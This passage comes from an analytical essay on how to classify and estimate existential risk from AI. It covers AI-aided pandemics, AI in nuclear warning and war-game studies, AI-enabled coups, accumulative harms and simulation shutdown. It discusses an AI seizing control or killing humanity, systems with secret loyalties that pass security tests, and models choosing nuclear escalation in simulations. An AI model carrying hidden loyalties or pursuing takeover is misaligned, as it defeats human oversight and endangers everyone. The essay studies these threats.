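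Other results suggest that the models helped a little. The model group did better on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, a larger share of that group reached the step. But people who used the models more did not do better on the one task with enough successes to check. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Over the weeks, people with the models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

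A real attempt could be harder or easier than the trial. The participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project, all of which would make a real attempt harder. But they were beginners who often struggled to get good answers, and language models have improved a great deal since. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable for estimating worst-case risk.

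### Design tools

None of this measures uplift in PANDEMIC, where skilled people use a specialised tool. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed research on both language models and biological tools and found it immature, often speculative and sometimes unclear about its methods. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Almost as many came out in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years.

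That shows how widely the tools have spread, but not how much they would help someone make a weapon. Many are also useful for protection. During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers used models trained on proteins to predict how the virus would evade immunity and to speed up vaccine development. This protection is relevant only when estimating the tools' net effect.

A trial like Hong and colleagues' would be hard to repeat for design tools, because it would have to test whether experts could use them to make something worse than anything in nature, and no ethics board should allow that. Estimates of uplift in PANDEMIC will therefore probably keep relying on indirect tests and expert opinion.

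Anthropic's 2026 system cards, which describe the abilities and risks of its new models, separate help with known weapons from help with novel ones. This is close to Sandbrink's distinction between wider access and a higher ceiling of harm. For existential risk, help with novel weapons matters more, because humanity has survived every pathogen it has met. Help with known weapons could make terrorism much deadlier without adding much to the chance of extinction.

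### Forecasts of epidemics

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people was. The median specialist put the risk at 0.3% a year without further advances in language models, and at 1.5% if the models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

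Taken at face value, these figures make AI a but-for cause of

(1.5 − 0.3)/1.5 = 80%

of the risk in a world with such models. That reads more into the forecasts than they can bear. A world whose chatbots match the best virologists would probably differ in other ways, such as having better laboratory robots, and some of the extra 1.2 percentage points could come from those.

The institute later asked forecasters about Hong and colleagues' trial, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. After seeing the results, most of them slightly lowered their estimates of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. They also predicted that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, an outbreak would be about twice as likely. The forecasters therefore think beginners' lack of laboratory skill is only part of what prevents an outbreak, which makes sense if some attackers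 already have the skill and others can't get the materials. The generalist "superforecasters", people with a strong record on other questions, had predicted the trial's results more accurately than the biologists had.

All these forecasts concern epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people, or about one in 80,000 people worldwide. Far worse epidemics also count, but the forecasts don't give a separate probability for them. It would therefore be a serious mistake to multiply the 1.5% by 100 years and call the result existential risk.

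### Could a pandemic kill everyone?

Sandbrink says that design tools might lead to pathogens "capable of posing an existential threat". A study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, tested this kind of claim. According to The Sociable, RAND's report of May 2025 considered nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. The team asked whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside intent, and did not count a collapse of civilisation that left survivors.

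Vermeer's team concluded that nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors even if an AI launched all of them, but it found pathogens a plausible threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An attack would have to kill 99.99995% of 8 billion people to leave only 4,000. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. It saw reaching everyone as the main difficulty, because some communities would cut themselves off as soon as they understood what was happening.

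Those communities matter out of proportion to their size. People who happen to survive an infection are scattered, so a city of a million might have a hundred survivors, most of them grieving and without working services. But an island that closes its harbour in time keeps its families, its skills and perhaps its farms. An estimate of extinction risk therefore depends more on whether anyone can get the pathogen to the last isolated groups than on how deadly it is.

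According to Scientific American, to kill everyone an AI would have to aim at extinction, gain control of the physical systems involved, get humans to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep going after human society had collapsed. Vermeer's team thought the attempt would fail if any of these were missing, and that none of its extinction scenarios could happen by accident.

People with a design tool could meet some of these conditions, but the last would be very hard for them. They would have to keep hunting for survivors while everything they relied on collapsed, and they could catch the disease themselves. The tool can improve the pathogen but can't hunt for survivors, which an AGI that controlled robots and factories might be able to do. Some apocalyptic groups also don't want human extinction. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, expected its own members to survive as an elect.

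*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to the three methods in the study. This is a fair criticism of any reassurance about AGI, but it doesn't apply to PANDEMIC, where the weapon is a pathogen by definition.

A pandemic could also, in theory, cause civilisation to collapse permanently, but it would leave buildings, machines and libraries intact, so the survivors would have more to rebuild with than after a nuclear war that killed as many. That makes permanent collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out. PANDEMIC is existential by assumption, but in the real world most pandemics made with narrow AI would be terrible without being existential, so estimates of existential risk from them should be far lower than estimates of the risk of mass death.

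### The case for counting it under biology

One way to classify such a pandemic is to ask who could prevent it. Sandbrink's main proposal is mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, because a design on a computer is harmless until somebody turns it into a physical agent. Screening could work whether the customer used a design tool, a chatbot or a textbook. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on RAND exercises in which participants responded to a fictional crisis called the "Viral Uplift Scenario". It proposes better biological surveillance and early warning, monitoring of proliferation, and stronger intelligence work. Most of this would be useful against any pandemic, including a natural one.

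If the people who can stop PANDEMIC mostly work in public health and biosecurity, it seems sensible to put the risk in their budget. They also have to deal with pathogens that people make without AI, and it would be odd to reclassify a laboratory's weapon because someone on its staff had used new software.

But some of the remedies apply to AI itself. Sandbrink also wants independent tests of models before release, and he raises the possibility of checking who uses the most powerful design tools. He warns that better design tools could weaken existing screening, so the people who run it will need help from AI developers. A biosecurity agency would therefore be less effective if it ignored AI.

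The rule also needs a limit. Vaccines and early warning would help against an AGI's biological attack too, so the rule would otherwise classify that attack as a biological risk. If screening stops the people in PANDEMIC from getting their pathogen, they probably have no other means of killing everyone, whereas an AGI that wanted humans out of the way could look for another weapon. Biological defences could therefore remove most of the existential risk from PANDEMIC, but only part of the risk from a hostile AGI.

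### Nielsen's argument about dangerous knowledge

The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen thinks people pay too much attention to who is in control. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) considers artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning systems that far outperform humans at nearly every intellectual task and can also act in the physical world. In his main example, a member of a doomsday cult asks an ASI to design a terrible virus and help release it.

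1. There may be a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easy technology that could end humanity or kill more than 90% of people. Nobody knows of one yet. Nielsen takes the idea from Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", in a slightly more extreme form.
2. An ASI would greatly speed up science, so it might find such recipes centuries early, or find some that humans would never have discovered.
3. Developers can train an ASI to refuse dangerous requests, but they cannot count on every ASI refusing. Armies, open-source projects and people who simply dislike restrictions will want versions without them. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who needed only a few hundred dollars to make an open model far more helpful with pandemic agents.
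4. Once many people have such systems, some of them will use a recipe for ruin, whether or not any machine ever escapes control.

Nielsen therefore sees the power that ASI confers as the basic danger, and a rogue ASI as one way that power could do harm. He thinks the focus on rogue machines has had two bad effects. It leads people who find them implausible to dismiss existential risk altogether, and it leads people who take them seriously to work on alignment, which makes AI a better product and so brings the dangerous knowledge closer.

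If he is right, whether an AI advises an attacker or carries out the attack itself matters much less than most definitions of AI risk suggest. An estimate that counted only loss of control would leave out the case of the cultist, even though the same AI supplied the same virus in both cases.

### Replies to Nielsen

In a June 2025 postscript, Nielsen responds to the objection that he is just talking about misuse. He accepts that this is "in some sense literally true" but says that it misses the point, because how people handle misuse affects the risk of rogue ASI, and vice versa. For example, making an ASI more obedient may reduce the chance that it rebels but also make it more useful to a murderer.

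Steven Byrnes makes a stronger reply. He argues that if one ASI comes to dominate the world, that ASI's goals will determine what happens, so alignment really is the goal. Nielsen answers that alignment would still be a means to safety, and that companies will pay for plenty of it anyway. This may be a good reason for a young researcher to choose another subject, but it doesn't answer Byrnes's point, because a single dominant ASI would lead to TAKEOVER if it were rogue and, at worst, to DICTATOR if it were obedient.

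Others would say humanity can deal with dangerous technologies as they appear, as it did with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Nielsen calls a version of this the best sceptical response and agrees that it usually works. But he doubts institutions could keep up with an ASI, and points out that defence can cost far more than attack. One person can start a fire for nothing, while the United States spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on fire safety. An aligned ASI might also help with defence, or decline to develop technologies that institutions can't yet handle. That would work only if nobody else had a less restrained ASI, which returns to the third step of his argument.

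The argument is most vulnerable at its first step, because there may be no recipe for ruin. Nielsen says that he and an acquaintance he greatly respects have opposite intuitions about this and that neither can prove the other wrong. RAND's work suggests that a cheap recipe for extinction would be hard to find, at least among pathogens, because some isolated people would survive. This weakens Nielsen's conclusion less than it might seem, because he uses "existential risk" as shorthand for catastrophes that might "only" kill hundreds of millions or billions of people. Swoboda and colleagues propose using the term primarily for the risk of extinction, which would make the survivors a serious objection to PANDEMIC.

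Nielsen also plays down a difference in motive between human misuse and misaligned AGI. Misuse on this scale requires somebody who wants nearly everyone dead, and Sandbrink thinks very few people do. Nielsen replies that many more people want power over others. But a person who wants to rule needs subjects, and has little reason to release a virus that might kill them all. A misaligned AGI wouldn't need either motive, because humans might just be in its way. It also might not need a recipe for ruin if people had already put it in charge of their robots, power stations and food supply.

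Nielsen argues convincingly that an estimate of risk from very powerful AI should include misuse of an ASI, since leaving it out would make the total too low. His argument is less helpful with PANDEMIC, because it assumes that ASI already exists, and a narrow design tool is nothing like a team of brilliant scientists who will do whatever a cultist asks. His underlying concern still applies, since a design tool can also uncover dangerous knowledge. But the hazard is then the knowledge, as he accepts, and how much of the risk to attribute to AI depends on whether people would have found that knowledge anyway.

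### Where PANDEMIC belongs

A pandemic made with narrow AI is both a biological catastrophe and a case of AI misuse. It isn't a risk from AGI, so an estimate labelled "existential risk from AGI" should leave it out. One labelled "existential risk from AI" should include it to the extent that the people who made the pathogen needed AI to do so.

Suppose a forecaster assigns a 1% probability to an existential pandemic that people make with narrow AI design tools, and thinks these tools double the chance of success without changing the number of attempts. Under the but-for test, half a percentage point counts as AI risk. The full percentage point counts as biological risk, so the two figures overlap, as they do for any risk with shared causes. Because the uplift from design tools is still so uncertain, the forecaster would do better to publish the 1% estimate and the assumed doubling than the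 half point alone.

If an AGI decides to kill humans and uses a pathogen, the whole risk counts as AGI risk, because the AGI made the decision and would probably have used something else if the pathogen had failed. A biosecurity agency can still include the case in its estimate, as long as it doesn't assume that stopping the pathogen would have stopped the AGI.

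## Does it count if AI is an instrument or a contributing factor?

In PANDEMIC, AI helps people make the weapon. In FALSE ALARM, the weapons already exist, and AI only gives bad information to the people who control them. In DICTATOR, AI works exactly as its owners want. Some researchers also worry about AI systems that don't kill anyone but leave societies less able to cope with wars, pandemics or AGI. The less directly AI causes the harm, the harder it is to say whether a catastrophe counts as an AI catastrophe.

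### AI and nuclear weapons

Analysts don't think that any state lets AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The latest yearbook from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), as reported in The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse* (2026), says that AI in nuclear command systems is probably limited to support functions such as maintenance and monitoring. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But SIPRI finds no consensus on what human control means. A president who has only a few minutes to accept or reject a machine's warning is in control only in a narrow sense.

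AI used outside the nuclear forces could also make nuclear war more likely. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Chernavskikh and Palayer, 2025) describes several ways this might happen. If AI speeds up conventional fighting, leaders have less time to understand what is happening and may miscalculate. A decision-support system that recommends an action without showing its reasons can bias a leader towards acting. AI might also threaten a state's second-strike forces, the weapons it expects to survive an enemy's first attack. A state that thinks autonomous drones are about to find its missile submarines might fire the missiles while it still can, in which case AI would have helped cause a nuclear war without making any mistake.

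FALSE ALARM is a simpler failure. SIPRI has warned that if states adopt military AI too early, nuclear systems could fail or be misused, accidentally turning a crisis into a nuclear war. Some states may be tempted to automate anyway. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automation can make a nuclear threat more credible, because humans have less power to call it off.

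### Language models in simulated crises

The recent experiments test language models, which might advise leaders or their staff. Jensen and colleagues gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, about half of them on how far to escalate a crisis. They varied the country and the wording, and put every question to every model five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers about escalation, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

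The models' advice also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% of them a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini was the most consistent on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States, which may partly reflect real differences in strategy. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so they can't say whether human advisers would have made fewer threats.

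Payne got far more violent results by having models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash fought 21 simulated crises, choosing each turn among 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of its games. None chose any of the eight options involving a concession, even when losing.

All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident. Payne's game occasionally replaced a player's move with a more extreme one, to represent something like a technical failure, without telling the opponent. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider nuclear campaign in the other, and it had already escalated far enough for the accidents to turn both into all-out war.

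GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. This fits the worry about short decision times only loosely, because a deadline in Payne's game mainly meant that whoever was behind was about to lose, whereas a real leader facing a possible attack lacks time to think. The scenarios with deadlines also differed from the others in other ways.

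The contrast between the two studies probably comes mostly from their design. Payne's models were trying to win a long contest, while Jensen and colleagues' models gave a single recommendation. Models were also aggressive in other war games. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes one in which five models managed a 14-day crisis and all were prone to sudden escalation. In another, which had no nuclear options, models could be more aggressive than human national-security experts. These results are good reasons not to let a language model be a president's only adviser. They don't give a probability of nuclear war, and none of the experiments tested an early-warning system, the part that fails in FALSE ALARM.

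### Could AI make false alarms rarer?

AI may also improve warning. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) says that AI enhances strategic warning but also brings new vulnerability and uncertainty. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A better system might not have made the error, but Petrov was suspicious partly because the system was new and he didn't fully trust it. An officer who has worked for years with an AI system that is nearly always right may be less inclined to doubt it when it is wrong.

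Suppose false alarms pose a 2% existential risk with older warning systems and a 1.5% risk with AI ones (these numbers are invented). If AI systems replace the older ones and a false alarm then destroys humanity, an AI error will have caused the catastrophe, even though adopting AI reduced the risk by 0.5 percentage points. A forecaster could list AI's contribution as 1.5 points, the risk of an AI system failing in this way, or as minus 0.5, the effect of replacing the older system. The second figure is more useful to anyone deciding whether to install the AI system.

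### Rule by obedient AGI

In the past, anyone who wanted to seize a state needed many people to cooperate. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government tried to take power and failed within days, partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this obstacle, because a small group, or even one person, could use machines to do the work of soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse.

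They describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace human staff with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. The leaders of an AI company could build systems with a secret loyalty, such as military robots that pass every security test and later carry out a coup for the people who trained them. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it for strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design until nobody could resist them. As in gradual disempowerment, institutions stop needing people, but here somebody exploits that on purpose.

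The argument is strongest if one group is well ahead. If several groups have comparable AI systems, a would-be dictator has to defeat the others' systems as well as their soldiers. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one developer. They also want developers to test for secret loyalties. Replacing an army would take time, and officers would probably notice that they were training their replacements. That would give people a chance to object, although a plan that relies on secret loyalties is designed to prevent this.

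A successful coup is not by itself an existential catastrophe, because the regime can still end when the dictator dies, quarrels with heirs or loses a war. For DICTATOR to happen, AGI has to make the regime permanent, perhaps by watching everybody, never mutinying and continuing to enforce the ruler's instructions after the ruler's death. The regime must also be safe from other countries, which may require it to dominate the world. A forecaster therefore needs one probability for the coup and another for the resulting regime becoming permanent. Permanence is much of the reason to call DICTATOR an AI catastrophe, because people have carried out coups without AI but have never made a regime permanent.

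Whether DICTATOR involves a loss of control depends on whose control is meant. The ruler can still correct the AGI or switch it off, so by the usual definition nobody has lost control of it, but everybody else is about as powerless as they would be in TAKEOVER.

A human coup could also turn into an AI takeover. A commenter on the forum version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who attempt such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power for itself, because they would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup and would have few humans left to keep it in check. This seems right, so some of the probability that people assign to human coups may belong to AI takeover.

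### Damage to shared knowledge

AI can also raise existential risk without taking part in the catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, by Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen, describes how AI that existed in 2022, or was expected soon after, can indirectly worsen established sources of existential risk. None of these effects requires AGI, though they can increase the risk from AGI too.

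| What AI affects | What may follow | Risks it could increase |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry between states | an arms race, a great-power war, less attention to other dangers | nuclear war, pathogens, misaligned AGI |
| State surveillance | governments that nobody can remove | lasting repression |
| The power of technology companies | more lobbying and weaker regulation | existential risk in general, through worse political decisions |
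| What people see and believe | polarisation and false beliefs | pandemics, climate change, and risk in general |
| Energy use | carbon emissions from training models | climate change |

AI can also contribute to a catastrophe indirectly, by changing what people believe. Social media companies earn money from attention, so their recommender systems favour posts that hold it, often by making people angry. Users end up in groups that believe different things and distrust the same institutions. Fewer of them then follow advice to quarantine or get vaccinated, and a pandemic that a united society might have contained spreads out of control. AI-generated images and video make this worse because they can spread falsehoods and let people dismiss real evidence as fake, which researchers call the "liar's dividend".

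Evidence since 2022 supports some links better than others. In ThePrint (2025), SIPRI's Matt Korda says that strikes on nuclear-related sites, combined with disinformation from third parties, risked turning that year's conventional conflict between India and Pakistan into a nuclear crisis. This supports the link from false information to nuclear danger, but Korda doesn't say that AI produced the disinformation.

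The link from recommender systems to polarisation looks weaker. Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues studied Facebook and Instagram users around the 2020 US election in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023). For three months, some users saw posts in chronological order instead of the algorithm's order. They spent less time on the platforms, but their polarisation did not measurably change. The experiment couldn't test what would happen if everyone's feed changed, or what years of algorithmic feeds had already done.

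Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen don't estimate how likely each route is. They suggest, very tentatively, that an effect that feeds into several risks may matter more than one that feeds into a single risk, so they single out rivalry between states for further research. But the number of connections is weak evidence of how strong they are. Surveillance, for example, connects only to lasting repression in their diagram, but it could still be worse than everything else on it.

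### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

Such harms might also combine, gradually weakening society's ability to recover until some shock causes a collapse that it can't reverse. Kasirzadeh calls this an accumulative catastrophe, as opposed to a decisive one. Kulveit and colleagues describe a different scenario, in which humans lose influence but society need not collapse and the economy may thrive.

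She illustrates the idea with a story set in 2040.

1. AI assistants and recommender systems feed people personalised propaganda. There are so many deepfakes and false stories that rational public debate is almost impossible.
2. Criminals take over household devices and use networks of them to attack power grids and communications. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens.
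3. Democracies adopt the kind of surveillance that autocracies already have, and people start censoring themselves.
4. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-led one.
5. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, markets crash and riots break out.
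6. People no longer trust official information, which makes it hard to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks also start to fail.
7. Governments are too busy with their own crises to work together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may collapse for good.

A proximate cause test would identify the cyberattack or the wars as the cause and leave out the first four steps. Kasirzadeh argues that a healthier society might have survived the attack.

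However, her trigger is rather large for this purpose. She says a modest disturbance could bring down a sufficiently fragile society, but a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents would be a disaster in any society. The story would support the accumulative idea better if the final shock were something countries cope with today, such as a bad harvest or a bank failure.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, so a local failure can quickly spread everywhere, as Covid-19 did. This connectedness is a good reason to expect a wider collapse, but not a permanent one. Countries recovered from the pandemic's disruption, and connections also help undamaged places send aid to damaged ones. Anyone who counts the 2040 story as existential still has to explain why the survivors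 never rebuild.

Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She sees the complexity as an advantage because it is realistic and shows what needs monitoring. Knowing what to monitor helps regulators more than forecasters. She acknowledges that accumulative risk is hard to quantify and proposes computer simulations of how the harms interact. Until such simulations exist and have passed some test against real events, a precise probability for this kind of catastrophe would be mostly guesswork.

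The term has since gained a second meaning. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses "accumulative AI risk" for harm that builds up through repeated interactions between people and AI, and contrasts it with existential risk. An estimate of accumulative risk may therefore not be about existential catastrophe. The paper's scenario is explicitly an illustration, not evidence that such harm always develops.

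### When everything counts

If any contribution from AI is enough, "existential risk from AI" would include almost every existential risk. Armies, ministries and newspapers are all likely to use AI in 2060, so a nuclear war that year would involve AI in its planning, its logistics and the news reports that alarmed people beforehand.

The but-for test is too broad when we apply it to one particular war. The historian A. J. P. Taylor argued that railway timetables helped start the First World War, because armies could not change their mobilisation plans once the trains were moving. Without railways that war would not have happened as it did, but hardly anyone would call it a railway catastrophe. It is more useful to ask whether railways made great wars *more likely*, which is the comparison Ord uses to measure a risk factor.

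Even so, some rule has to exclude trivial contributions, and one option is to set a minimum size. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen leave out some effects of AI on cybersecurity because they judge them too small, but they include the carbon from training models. They cite an estimate of 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide for one language model, which is about one part in 120 million of the roughly 37 billion tonnes the world emits from fossil fuels each year. Newer models use far more energy, but even a thousand times as much carbon dioxide would be less than one part in 100,000. Any sensible size limit would therefore exclude emissions from training.

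A minimum size can also exclude small contributions that add up to a large one. Suppose ten uses of AI each add 0.1 percentage points of existential risk, and the minimum is 0.5 points. None of them counts, although together they add 1 point. The accumulative hypothesis is about this kind of contribution. Applying the minimum to AI as a whole avoids the problem, but it requires estimating the combined effect.

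Another option is to count only harms that people could have foreseen, as the law often does. This rule is fair for assigning blame but strange for forecasting, because it excludes surprises, which may be among the most dangerous possibilities. It also makes the category grow as people study it. For example, once researchers publish a diagram of the ways AI could worsen a pandemic, all of those ways are foreseeable and would count.

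A more practical rule counts a catastrophe if changing something about AI would have prevented it. This focuses attention on what developers and regulators can do. But a broad reading of the rule includes MISSED RESCUE, as the 2021 survey's definition did. The rule can also distract from better remedies. Testing a warning system more carefully would help prevent FALSE ALARM, but taking missiles off high alert would give leaders time to check any warning, whether or not AI had produced it.

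| Cut-off | Carbon from training models | Recommender systems that weaken a pandemic response | FALSE ALARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum size | excluded | unknown, because nobody has measured the effect | counts if AI makes such launches likelier by enough |
| Foreseeable | counts | counts | counts |
| AI remedy exists | counts | counts | counts |

Only the size limit narrows the category much. Foreseeability and the existence of a remedy mainly help assign blame and work. A forecaster should therefore estimate how much AI changes the probability of each kind of catastrophe, and say which effects were too small or too uncertain to include. Many of these estimates will be very rough, especially for damage to shared knowledge.

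### FALSE ALARM and DICTATOR

FALSE ALARM is a nuclear risk to which AI may contribute. A warning system does only one kind of task, so the case doesn't belong in an estimate of risk from AGI. An estimate of nuclear risk should include the full risk of a launch caused by a false alarm, but an estimate of existential risk from AI should include only how much AI increases that risk compared with older warning systems, which could be zero or negative.

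DICTATOR belongs in an estimate of risk from AGI, provided the regime could not have become permanent without AGI. An estimate of loss of control should leave it out because it is misuse. Forecasters who include both DICTATOR and TAKEOVER should give them separate figures, because a measure that prevents one may make the other more likely. For example, an AGI that obeys every order is less likely to rebel, but it is also the kind a dictator needs. If a coup begins with obedient AGI that later stops obeying, forecasters should count the outcome once, as a takeover with the coup as one of its causes.

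## Would a simulation shutdown or another acausal effect count?

FALSE ALARM and DICTATOR take place entirely on Earth, but in SHUTDOWN our world is a computer simulation, and whoever runs it stops it because humans built AGI. The AGI may have harmed nobody. People often group this case with "acausal" effects, in which decisions made in different places tend to match without influencing each other. The two ideas are different, and only a shutdown might need its own line in a risk estimate.

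### The simulation argument

People take simulation shutdown seriously mainly because of an argument in Nick Bostrom's *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003). A civilisation with vastly more computing power than ours, which he calls "posthuman", could run detailed simulations of people like its own ancestors. If a mind depends on the pattern of computation and not on the material running it, the simulated people would be conscious, and they couldn't tell their world from an original one.

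Let *p* be the fraction of civilisations like ours that reach the posthuman stage, *q* the fraction of those that run ancestor simulations, and *N* the average number that each of these runs. If a simulated history contains about as many people as a real one, the share of people like us who live in simulations is

*s* = *pqN* / (*pqN* + 1).

Suppose one civilisation in ten becomes posthuman, one in a hundred of those runs ancestor simulations, and each runs a million. Then *pqN* is 1,000 and *s* is about 99.9%. A million may be far too low. Greene (2018), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, gives a conservative estimate that one computer could simulate all of human history a million times every second. With *N* that large, *s* can be small only if *p* or *q* is minute. So at least one of these must be true:

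1. Almost no civilisations like ours reach the posthuman stage.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations run ancestor simulations.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours is in a simulation.

In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom calls the argument basically sound but stresses that it doesn't show which of its alternatives is true. According to Greene, Bostrom suggests dividing one's confidence among them, which gives about a one-in-three chance that we are simulated.

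In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom had already listed simulation shutdown among the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct. He ranked it third, below the misuse of nanotechnology and nuclear war but just above badly programmed superintelligence, though he offered the ranking mainly as a basis for discussion. Shutdown is much less prominent in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, where Bostrom mentions simulators as possible adversaries that humanity might encounter after reaching technological maturity.

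His definition of existential catastrophe may not cover SHUTDOWN. If the simulators' own ancestors lived on a real Earth, the simulators are Earth-originating intelligent life, and they would survive. Greene considers the related argument that a shutdown would be less bad because sentient life would continue elsewhere. He replies that sentient life would probably also continue elsewhere after any disaster on an unsimulated Earth, since the universe probably contains other life. Most people would still call a shutdown an existential catastrophe, since everyone they know would cease to exist.

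### Why AGI might lead to a shutdown

Greene's reason is the amount of computation that nested simulations would require. Every computation inside a simulation ultimately runs on the simulators' computers. If a simulated civilisation runs a thousand simulations of its own, and each of those does the same, the original computer has to support a million worlds two levels down. Ordinary computing needs a limited and fairly predictable amount of power, even for an enormous machine that proves theorems.

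Programmers usually stop a program that exhausts their resources, and Greene thinks simulators might do the same. They could instead alter the simulated world so that its computers fail or its people lose interest in simulations. But such changes could make the results useless to researchers who, for example, need to compare many realistic histories to learn what caused the First World War.

Greene writes about simulation technology, not AGI. Turchin, Batin and colleagues connect the two in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019), because they expect a new superintelligent AI to start running its own simulations. In their ranking of shutdown scenarios by likelihood, overloaded computers come first and a shutdown soon after AGI comes second.

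They also think a simulation might end once the period it was built to study is over. A future AI might want to know how AIs like itself arise, and aliens might simulate civilisations like ours to find out how often they destroy themselves. Stopping the program before AGI arrived would lose the most interesting data, but running it long afterwards would take a great deal of computing power. Turchin and colleagues therefore expect most simulations of this kind to end shortly after modelling AGI. They make an exception for simulations meant to resurrect the dead, whose inhabitants would move on to an afterlife.

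The simulators might also fear what humans had built. Turchin and colleagues list confining and testing a first AGI as one possible purpose of a simulation, and they expect simulators to turn off or punish a hostile one. This is a weaker reason for ending the whole world, because simulators who feared only the AGI could delete it and leave the humans alone, or restore an earlier saved copy of the simulation.

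### Three objections

We know almost nothing about the simulators' motives. Greene extrapolates from present-day research and programming, which he admits is difficult. If we are in a simulation, everything we know about computers and human curiosity comes from inside it and may not hold outside. Turchin and colleagues reply that the simulators needn't be human descendants, since any advanced civilisation might simulate us. That makes it more plausible that somebody would run such a simulation, but it also makes their reasons for stopping it harder to guess.

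If a small chance of shutdown is a reason not to build AGI, the same reasoning can also support building it. Turchin and colleagues quote the economist Robin Hanson, who suggested in 2001 that people who might be simulated should be entertaining and try to take part in pivotal events. Few events would be more pivotal than building AGI. Simulators who wanted to see what kind of AGI humans make might end a simulation in which humans banned it forever.

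Slate Star Codex's *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019) argues that any realistic civilisation will discuss whether it is simulated, so simulators can't panic whenever this happens. They would presumably expect AGI too, if they had built it themselves at a similar stage. This is a good answer to the idea that AGI would alarm them, but an event they expect can still take too much computing power to simulate.

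The third objection concerns the reference class, the group from which we imagine ourselves to be a random draw. Turchin and colleagues use such reasoning to argue that our simulation will probably end soon. If the present is a random moment in the simulation's run, there is an even chance that it has less time left than it has already used. But we can't tell from observation which start date to use. The simulation has an even chance of ending within about 126 years if it began in 1900, or within 5,000 years if it began with recorded history 5,000 years ago.

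The same problem affects the claim that an unusual life is evidence of being simulated. Turchin and colleagues guess that about 1,000 people work on preventing global catastrophes, which might make those people suspect that somebody is simulating this period because of them. But they concede that the comparison should include only people who know about the simulation argument, many of whom work on catastrophic risks, so being one of the 1,000 may not be surprising. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that nobody had solved the general problem of choosing a reference class.

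Turchin and colleagues point out that about 20 years of discussing the simulation argument without a shutdown is weak evidence that simulators tolerate the discussion, because nobody in a terminated simulation is around to notice.

### A cause from outside our physics

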